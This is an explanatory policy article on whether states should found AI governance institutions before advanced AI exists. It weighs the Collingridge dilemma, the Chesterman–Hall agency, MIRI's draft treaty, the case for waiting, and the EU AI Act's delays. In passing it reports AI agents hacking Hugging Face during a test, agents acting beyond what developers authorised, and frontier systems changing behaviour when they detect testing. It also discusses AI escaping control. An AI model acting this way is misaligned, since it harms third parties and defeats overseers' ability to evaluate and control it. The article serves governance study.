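# Building AI Governance Institutions Before Advanced AI: The Proposal and Whose Interests It Would Serve

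## What building AI governance first means

Building AI governance first is the proposal that states should found bodies to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone builds it. Such a body might oversee AI systems that make consequential decisions by themselves, such as moving large sums of money or balancing the load on a power grid. The proposal raises the questions of whether the body should exist before the systems do and, if so, who would shape it, given that the states and companies best placed to found it are often the ones developing the technology.

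### Institutions and their functions

A governance institution is a standing body with a mandate, members and procedures that assesses AI, sets rules for it or inspects it. A law alone is not one, and neither is a pledge that companies sign once. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, roughly measure how complete such a body is by giving it one point for each of five features: a published charter, a permanent staff, its own funding, a voting procedure and a settled list of members. WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, scored 1 out of 5 in June 2026, when it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. The European Union's AI Act scored 5 because of the apparatus that carries it out.

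Some writers use "institution" more loosely. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, counts informal groups of states such as the G7 as institutions too. So a call to "build an institution" can mean anything from an annual meeting to a treaty organisation with inspectors, and the case for founding one kind early may not apply to another.

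Most proposals borrow from older organisations, and four of these illustrate four separate functions.

Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published climate research for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and they use defined terms to state how certain each finding is. The panel does no research of its own and does not tell governments what to do, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

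The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), created by a 1944 convention, helps governments agree on technical standards for flying, which they then write into their own regulations. ICAO says each state has sovereign responsibility for interpreting and applying these standards.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material present and swipe surfaces for dust that might contain traces of undeclared work. The IAEA has over 275 inspectors and a legal duty to apply these safeguards for 190 states. This kind of work is called verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or monitoring that a party keeps its commitments.

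Twelve states founded CERN, the European laboratory for joint research in particle physics, under a convention that took effect in 1954. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits CERN to pure and fundamental research, and it has no concern with military work.

None of these organisations can force a state to take part. Even the IAEA inspects a state only under an agreement with that state, and the five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. An "IAEA for AI" modelled on the existing agency would have the same limits.

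The four functions also omit helping countries gain access to the technology, which is one of eight functions that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists. For many poorer states, access may be the main reason to join any such institution, and Guey and colleagues find that WAICO's stated agenda centres on it.

### Who makes the rules, and how firmly they hold

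A national body gets its authority from a government or legislature and can compel companies on its territory, while an international body gets its authority from its member states and can usually reach companies only through them. National and regional rules can still affect AI abroad without an international body. Export controls on AI chips affect developers in other countries, and companies that adapt a product to the law of a large market, such as the European Union, sometimes sell the same version everywhere, which lawyers call the Brussels effect.

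Rules also differ in legal force. Binding rules, such as treaties and statutes, create legal duties, while non-binding ones, such as declarations and codes of conduct, rely on reputation and goodwill. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls the international response to AI so far "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding". Legal force matters, but a non-binding rule with regular checks might well change more than a binding treaty that nobody checks. ICAO's standards are not formally binding, yet they work well in practice because the convention gives them weight and audits show which states fall short.

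Under a consensus rule, any single member can block a decision. This makes joining safer for a state that fears being outvoted, but it also lets that state stop every rule it dislikes. Founders who want wide membership and founders who want effective rules will therefore often disagree about whether to require consensus. ICAO's Council does not require it. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*, the Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote and decides most other matters by simple majority, and no member has a veto.

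AI already has a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies and rules on one subject with no single body in charge. It includes the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Council of Europe's AI convention, a network of national safety institutes, and a new expert panel and forum at the United Nations. A new institution might bring order to this system, or it might only add another forum to those from which states can pick the one that suits them.

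Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. Even without bribery, a regulator that depends on an industry for data, technical advice and future staff can come to see problems as the industry sees them. Chesterman observes that the leading AI companies increasingly control the expertise and infrastructure on which effective governance depends. Strictly, capture happens only to a regulator that once had some independence. If interested parties write the mandate and voting rules when an institution is founded, they may not need to capture it later, and measures against capture, such as limits on hiring from industry, would do little to reduce the influence those rules give them.

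### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument about timing goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why societies struggle to steer a technology at any stage. Early on, people do not yet know which harms to prevent. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes Collingridge as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." People can learn what the harms are by waiting, but Collingridge writes, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

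The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains each half. A young technology has no settled form, and its effects appear only after people deploy it at scale and adjust their habits and businesses to it. By then, its owners, workers and customers have a stake in keeping it, and they resist controls. Chesterman gives an example of each kind of mistake. He writes that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and that governments are now struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction.

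Regulators have controlled some new technologies well, although the dilemma, taken literally, would make that impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to new products that cause familiar kinds of pollution, whose dangers regulators understood well enough. Civil aviation and nuclear power are more surprising successes, since their worst accidents are rare and hard to predict. Regulators had good means of control there because a fairly small number of facilities or standard designs carried most of the risk, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add several independent layers of protection. In many other cases, such as exhaust fumes from cars, regulators caught up late, which is tolerable only where the damage builds gradually and people can still stop or repair it.

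The same article places diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description rather well. AI looks easier to control, at least for now, because a small number of companies decide what the most capable models are, how fast they arrive and with what safeguards. A regulator would therefore have few companies to deal with. Collingridge described the early life of a technology in the same way, as a time of poor knowledge but fairly good means of control.

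One possible solution is for states to found an institution first, give it staff and a right to information, and leave most of the rules until the evidence improves. This is close to Collingridge's own advice. As Genus and Stirling recount it, he recommended keeping several options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to change. His advice on entrenchment also applies to founders, because institutions become entrenched too. A voting rule that suits the founding members may prove as hard to change as any technology.

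Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He also wanted to give more people a say over technology and to reduce incumbent interests' control of it. Readers who take only the advice to act early from Collingridge miss these aims, which bear on who would control an AI institution.

### Which systems count as advanced

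Proposals draw the line between ordinary and advanced AI in very different places. Ho and colleagues use "advanced AI" to mean systems that are "highly capable and general purpose". That covers today's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In an earlier proposal summarised in *International AI Institutions*, Chesterman drew his main red line at autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and AI that people might be unable to control or contain.

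Other proposals look further ahead. The same review describes a plan by Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy for a global watchdog that would track projects aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and would halt unlawful ones. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI focused on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Their post, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) dates to 23 May 2023, called for an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also focuses on superintelligence, but the preparations it recommends begin with more immediate steps, including tracking AI chips and developing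 ways to verify where they are and what they are running.

The campaign group PauseAI wants to require an international agency's approval for every training run above a certain size, a rule that avoids describing capabilities. Lawyers call this kind of trigger a compute threshold. The law applies once a developer uses a given amount of computation to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

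All of these lines move over time. The "frontier" moves by definition whenever a better model appears. Descriptions of capability age quickly. In 2023 Ho and colleagues listed automated software development and the generation of text and video among the powerful capabilities that might need safeguards, and ordinary consumer products now do all of these. A compute threshold is a fixed number, but the capability it corresponds to changes. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. To the extent that this comes from better algorithms rather than cheaper chips, developers need fewer operations to reach the same performance, and models as capable as those that once crossed the threshold will later fall below it.

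It is also too late to found an institution before any AI acts autonomously, because some AI agents already act on their own in ways their developers did not authorise. "Before" has to mean before systems more capable than today's. A threshold set at superintelligence would last longer, since superintelligence does not exist yet, but founders would have no example of it to examine. A threshold closer to today's systems is easier to define but will need revising sooner, which is a reason to ask who may revise it under any proposal, and by what vote.

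### The positions and what divides them

Those who would build first want a permanent body, with members and staff, already working when more capable AI systems arrive. Others would wait until people understand the risks well enough to write sound rules. A third group would apply or adapt existing bodies and law, which states have tended to prefer, according to *International AI Institutions*. Some distrust any institution whose founders stand to gain from it, whenever it is created.

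They disagree on four questions. The first is whether states can agree on an institution before the technology is in use, when most of them cannot yet see what they would gain or lose. The second is whether anyone can write rules for systems nobody has seen. A standard-setting body would have to do this, but a panel that only assesses evidence largely would not. The third is whether members can keep an institution from serving the interests of a few of them, or of the companies it oversees. The fourth is whether the states and companies with the most capable systems will accept oversight, given that even nuclear inspectors depend on consent.

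## The case for building the institutions first

People who want to build institutions first do not all propose the same institution. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) is one recent call. The Straits Times published it on 6 July, in the week of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Southampton, were both involved in the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI.

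Chesterman and Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build up their regulators, and give states a trusted place to share information about the risks of frontier AI, but it would not license every model. They give four reasons for it: the speed of AI development, the fragmentation of national rules, the weak accountability of companies and the unequal spread of benefits. Only the first is a reason to hurry, because the other three would justify an agency even if AI stopped improving, and so do little to settle when states should found it.

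The case for founding AI governance institutions early rests on four separate arguments, whose strength depends partly on how fast more capable systems arrive. Progress may be gradual, so that people notice new harms while they are still small, or it may come in a jump. The mechanism usually proposed for a jump is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that such a loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the work coding agents now do for AI developers may be an early stage of this loop. It also reports the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production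 before they change much.

### Institutions take years to found

The simplest argument is that founding a working institution may take longer than the time left before states need one. If so, states that wait for a clear need will get their institution too late. Chesterman and Hall write that AI capabilities are advancing faster than governments can legislate, regulators can hire staff or courts can assign responsibility. International agreements can take even longer. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they concluded the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991.

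Delay may also make inspection harder. According to *An International Agreement*, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for nine years, the number would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000. A training run that now needs 20,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could probably find, would then need about one. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even a few more years would shrink the facilities that inspectors have to look for. In the meantime, more chips would spread around the world, and governments that grasped the military value of AI might build secret data centres.

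This supports starting work early, which is not quite the same as founding an institution early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the agreement, puts much of its effort into having a text ready. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will can appear abruptly, for example after a near miss, and that states may then act fast. Before any state has signed anything, engineers could also develop ways to verify what AI chips are doing. A framework convention, which CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes, lies between starting work and founding an institution, because states usually agree on aims and procedures first and leave detailed duties to later protocols.

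The argument is strongest when states have slightly more time than they need to found an institution. If AI improves gradually over several decades, they can probably wait for the first clear warnings before they begin. If AI capabilities jump within two years and founding an institution takes five, one begun today will not be ready in time, and a few governments might do better to take emergency measures.

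### The veil of uncertainty

People find it easier to agree on fair rules for dividing something when none of them knows who will end up with it. Political theorists call this condition a veil of uncertainty. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the uncertainty is real, whereas Rawls asked his readers to imagine not knowing their place in society.

Applied to AI, the argument assumes that several states might be the first to build a far more capable system and that none of them knows which it will be. Each state therefore has to judge a proposed institution knowing that it might hold the system or face a rival that does. It would like the freedom to use the system as it chose, but it would fear a rival with the same freedom. So each state has some reason to accept a rule that binds whichever state is first. Once one state has the system, its companies and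 armed forces come to depend on the freedom they already have. That state might still accept oversight, but it would do so knowing that the rule would bind it.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose that without an institution the winner gains 10 units of whatever a state values and the loser loses 6, while with an institution each gains 3. A state that gives itself a probability *p* of winning expects 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) without the institution. At even odds that comes to 2, which is less than 3, so the state prefers the institution. At a probability of 60 per cent it comes to 3.6, so the state refuses. The break-even point is about 56 per cent, so a state can refuse the institution even when it is far from sure of winning.

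Uncertainty also helps only if it makes states doubt their own chances. If both states in the example believe they have a 60 per cent chance, both refuse, although they cannot both be right. This may well happen with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, and that current measurements are imprecise, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently. The paper warns that both might go to war expecting to win. The same optimism could also cause negotiations to fail.

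A more basic objection is that the veil of ignorance has already gone. The United States and China lead the field, a few companies build the most capable models, and most other states know that they will not be first. The leaders know their position too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else. In September 2026 he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against an AI race.

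One reply is that leading today does not guarantee winning. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is a small lead to rely on for a country's security, and some analysts think espionage could make any advantage temporary. The race also may not be fully under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no obvious public sign, in China's statements or behavior, that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that it might feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing a race. On this view, the two governments still have a chance to bargain before either fully commits to racing.

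A stronger reply is that the winner, whoever it is, may be unable to control what it builds. Suppose, in the same example, that racing carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100 units, and that the institution removes this danger. A state certain of winning now expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, from racing, and does better with the institution. But it has to believe in the danger, and with these numbers a sure winner that puts the risk below about 6 per cent will still race. *An International Agreement* concedes that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. This reply therefore shifts the argument from timing to how dangerous the technology is, and the two governments may disagree about that with each other or with the experts.

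Chesterman and Hall would start an agency without the leading AI states. They see the problem as mainly one between public authorities and private companies, since all states face technology that private firms develop with little public oversight. States such as France, India, Japan and Singapore could start the agency with willing scientists, civil society groups and companies, which would avoid a veto at the outset. The United States and China, which Chesterman and Hall consider indispensable in the long run, could join later. But the benefit of a veil of uncertainty was that the eventual winner would have accepted the rules before it won, and a coalition of states that expect not to win would lack that benefit.

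If AI arrives gradually, the lead may change hands several times and no single winner may emerge. Some uncertainty would then last longer and early agreement would be less urgent, though interests would still harden as Collingridge described. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would end the uncertainty abruptly, and a state with an overwhelming advantage might no longer need to bargain with anyone.

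### Harms that nobody can undo

The argument from irreversibility is that regulators could catch up late with car exhaust but could not do so with some harms from advanced AI. The clearest case is an AI that permanently escapes human control. *An International Agreement* treats misuse, mass unemployment and even unprecedented catastrophes as things humanity can probably survive, and focuses its main argument on AI capable of permanently disempowering people.

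People could also do irreversible damage with AI systems they control. For example, an autocracy with an automated army and police force might not fall as earlier ones did, because it would need fewer people to obey it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, include AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that rapid progress would bring, and also discuss value lock-in, in which one group's values become fixed for a very long time. They argue that people cannot always leave such problems for future AI systems to solve, and so should start preparing now.

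Chesterman and Hall list forms a first AI crisis might take, including a cyberattack, a financial shock, a rupture in the labour market and a biological incident. Countries have recovered from most of these before, at great cost. Chesterman and Hall claim that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage. For crises like these, someone who thought early rules would be expensive or badly designed could weigh the cost of the rules against the cost of repair. That comparison doesn't work for permanent harm, because it can't be repaired later.

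OpenAI was already one of the leading developers when it made this argument in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). The post said of existential risk that "we can't just be reactive", and compared superintelligence with nuclear energy and synthetic biology. It suggested that the leading developers should coordinate, perhaps through one project run by major governments or an agreed limit on how much AI capability could grow each year. It also said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the future agency's rules, which individual countries could then put into law.

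OpenAI's proposal was a weaker call to build first than it sounds. It said the world would need the agency "eventually" and gave no date. It wanted companies and open-source projects working below the threshold to remain free of licences and audits, and it judged the risks of then-current systems to be comparable with those of other internet technologies. It also argued against trying to stop superintelligence, which it thought would require something like global surveillance and might still fail. The agency would therefore have overseen OpenAI's future work but not its existing products. On 2 July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in the Financial Times for a "simple framework" for advanced AI. Chesterman and Hall describe it as a US-led forum of governments, technical experts and others, and complain that it leaves out the UN entirely.

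Irreversibility is a weaker reason for haste if AI improves gradually, because smaller failures should come first and people can learn from them. States can already study one such failure, in which AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026. A sudden jump in capability would remove the chance to learn from smaller failures, and misleading early evidence might do the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so good test results may not predict what a system does later. *An International Agreement* adds that the hardest control problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, regulators could spend years of slow progress learning to handle the wrong problems.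 Power could also become concentrated gradually, without any single step that seems to require action.

### Practice before a crisis

The fourth argument for founding institutions early is that new institutions can do little until their staff and member governments have built skills and relationships through practice, and a crisis leaves no time to start. Inspectors have to learn what a suspicious training run looks like, and governments have to learn which reports they can trust and whom to call in an emergency. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026), a chapter on superintelligence and the law, presents proposals for licensing, transparency and an international oversight body as ways of "institutionalizing accountability before autonomy escapes reach".

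*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that the Cold War superpowers took decades to develop their imperfect procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing similar exists for AI more advanced than people. The superpowers also found that they could share some safety technology. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it would not benefit if its enemy lost control of its arsenal. Similarly, no state would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence.

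The same paper, however, expresses uncertainty about an international agency, because proposals for one face some of the obstacles that long defeated plans to control atomic energy internationally. It suggests that joint research on AI safety might succeed even where such plans fail, and recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as an important first step. Chesterman and Hall note that a network of national AI institutes is already developing shared ways to measure and evaluate AI. They want an agency to host this work globally and extend it beyond wealthy states. Much of this work could begin without a new institution, but governments can let an informal network lapse more easily than an agency, and poorer states may have no national institute to represent them.

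This argument depends less than the other three on how fast AI advances. If progress is gradual, a working staff gets better at its job with each new model. A sudden jump might leave the staff's methods out of date, but officials from different governments would at least know one another and have a way to share what they saw. The argument can justify only a modest institution, because a forum that practises incident reporting needs far less power than one that can halt a training run.

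### No superintelligence until an institution exists

Some people go further and would allow superintelligence to be built only once safeguards are in place. An institution founded early might still arrive after the system it should oversee, and delaying the system avoids this. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once a broad consensus of scientists held that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Chesterman counts about 68,000 signatories by late 2025, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

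Not all signatories describe the call for a prohibition in the same way. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause campaigners sought in 2023. Both readings fit the text because a conditional prohibition can last for a few years or forever.

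The Statement names no institution to judge either condition. Someone would have to decide how many dissenting scientists a "broad" consensus can include, and whose public has to consent. The institute's own poll, which Hardin reports, covered only Americans. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That seems to overstate the result, because people can dislike unregulated development, or have no opinion of it, without opposing a race. A body authorised to interpret such figures would have much of the power to decide when the prohibition ends.

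By September 2026 the institute was asking for national measures as well. Aguirre, its chief executive, urged every country to require developers to get a licence before they build or release a system, make companies and their executives liable for harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Countries can adopt these measures without an international agreement, which may explain their appeal in the week that Trump rejected one.

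MIRI's draft agreement, first published in November 2025, describes the institution that the Statement leaves out. The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Other countries would join later. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, inspect facilities, test models and update most technical definitions, subject to the Council's veto. The agreement's main limits are as follows.

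| What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP | Developers report the run, and inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specialised runs that the technical body authorises |
| Clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Owners must move them into monitored facilities |

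These limits are strict. Sixteen H100 chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. As of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. The draft would forbid new training at even a tenth of that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Because better algorithms can raise capability without more computation, the draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that need much less computation.

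American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a monitored training run on site, and the technical body could pause a run that alarmed it. Members could request inspections at short notice, and the two founders would also use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other. Members could impose sanctions on a state or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, launch targeted cyber or military attacks against it. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

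*An International Agreement* argues that states should not wait to pause AI development, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities and a later limit may come too late. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments must monitor everyone who runs it as well as control training. This argument is strongest if capabilities can jump. If they rise slowly and testers can measure them well, states could let developers get closer to the danger before stopping them, and would give up much less. The paper accepts that its plan would give up beneficial uses of AI, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. But it considers the present course worse even on authoritarian abuse, because that course might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Chesterman doubts that prohibition alone would hold,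 since it may drive development underground or offshore and lawmakers cannot easily define what they are forbidding. He nevertheless notes that red lines exist for human cloning and for biological and chemical weapons.

The draft gives control to the two leading states, the United States and China, because their consent matters most, rather than relying on a veil of uncertainty. It says the Council might never include anyone else. Other members would accept limits and inspections under a body on which they have no vote, and either leading state could block any decision to relax the limits. These terms may be necessary to get both to sign, but so far neither has shown that it would. MIRI therefore sets out a gradual path, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then open secure channels between senior officials,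 tell each other about major training runs and test verification methods together. They would conclude the agreement that creates the inspectorate only after these steps.

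## The case for waiting or using existing bodies

People who oppose founding an AI agency now tend to give one of two reasons. Some want to wait for evidence before making rules, because they think early rules target the wrong problems, burden useful work and are hard to repeal. They might still favour a central agency later. Others are willing to act now, but would rather use the many organisations that already deal with parts of AI than create a single new body.

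### Why rules might follow evidence

The best-known case for waiting is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread roughly as earlier technologies did, because companies have to reorganize their work around it and people test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their view, an owner would switch off a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

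The attack on Hugging Face challenges this view because it happened during a test, before anyone had adopted the AI agents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that slow adoption doesn't delay the harm human attackers can do with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the most feared outcome, in which a highly capable AI acts against its makers' intentions with catastrophic results, a speculative risk. They mean that research might show the risk is zero. They class it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled whether it would. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle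 it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government that waits will learn something valuable before it commits itself, but it will learn much less if the risk is more like that of war.

Governments that acted early have made some lasting mistakes. Chesterman notes that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer. In 2013 Tim Wu was still writing in the New Yorker about how to fix what he called the worst law in technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) adds the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping but which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.

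Early restrictions can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The US government once considered encryption software dangerous because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It controlled exports of the software, proposed that products include a way for the authorities to decrypt messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. Narayanan and Kapoor take this history as a warning against limiting what AI companies can release, though it also shows that governments can reverse an early mistake.

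Lawmakers also have to sort a technology into categories before they know which ones matter. A law that labels all AI used in hiring "high-risk" applies that label both to software that rejects applicants and to software that only turns scanned applications into text. California's legislature tried to sort AI models by cost instead. SB 1047, which it passed in the summer of 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

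Winter and Bullock think the definition in an earlier version of SB 1047 would have aged better because a regulator could have updated it more easily. That criticism of the bill is narrower than an argument for waiting. Most of these examples are evidence against writing technical details into a statute. They are weaker evidence against founding a regulator early, and a regulator with power to revise the details might have prevented some of the trouble.

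### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a larger test case, and both sides can cite it. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, most of its duties depended on what people used an AI system for. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and people could use the model behind it for almost anything. Before adopting the Act in 2024, lawmakers hurriedly added duties for general-purpose models, including some duties that depend on a compute threshold.

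The EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package of changes to digital law. Lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest and rushed them through to take effect before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

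In the preamble, the Council of the EU and the Parliament explain that delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for supervising AI and checking compliance made the burden on companies heavier than expected. In its account of its consultations, on the parliamentary document exchange IPEX, the Commission also mentions a lack of guidance. The Commission was partly responsible for that lack, because it was due to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk and postponed them for a second time, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*.

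Supporters of waiting can argue that lawmakers fixed duties and dates before anyone knew how companies would meet them. Supporters of building first can reply that the institutions, unlike the duties, were not ready on time. The official explanation fits this reply rather well, since it lists missing standards, certifiers and national authorities and includes no claim that the Act targeted the wrong systems. The AI Act gets full marks for its institutions on Guey and colleagues' checklist, but much of the national apparatus was still unfinished two years after the Act came into force.

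The episode is mixed evidence on whether early rules are hard to repeal. The EU moved its deadlines within about eight months of the Commission's proposal, despite objections from both sides. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Renew Europe and three groups to its right wanted more simplification, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". The same amendment added a ban on AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the changes for a broad pause.

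The Act's definitions may be harder to change than its deadlines. Some of its duties fall only on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The regulator has much discretion over which models belong in this category, but it cannot redefine the category to cover companies instead of models. According to Winter and Bullock, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and so taken on all the duties that come with it.

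### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience while the evidence comes in. Following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, they define resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. People take steps beforehand to limit the damage, without having to predict exactly what will cause it. Against phishing emails written by AI, for example, they would improve email filters, browsers and staff training, because a request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

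Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. If someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails, and a society that relied on it has no other defence prepared. In May 2026 they judged that publicly available capabilities were at most a few months behind the frontier, and that restrictions could therefore delay public access by only that long.

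They also propose a test for how much justification a measure needs. A government needs more if it restricts people because of harm it only anticipates, if the burden falls on someone other than the wrongdoer, or if it acts by decree rather than through ordinary lawmaking. To prevent an anticipated catastrophe, MIRI's draft agreement would restrict developers who have harmed nobody, although states could still ratify it in the usual way. The agency that Chesterman and Hall propose would hardly restrict anyone.

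Much of that agency's work resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. Their list includes technical expertise in government, international cooperation, early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection. Unlike many builders, they would prefer several regulators, ideally in competition, to a single one in charge of everything. They admit that dividing authority this way, like making powerful models widely available, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

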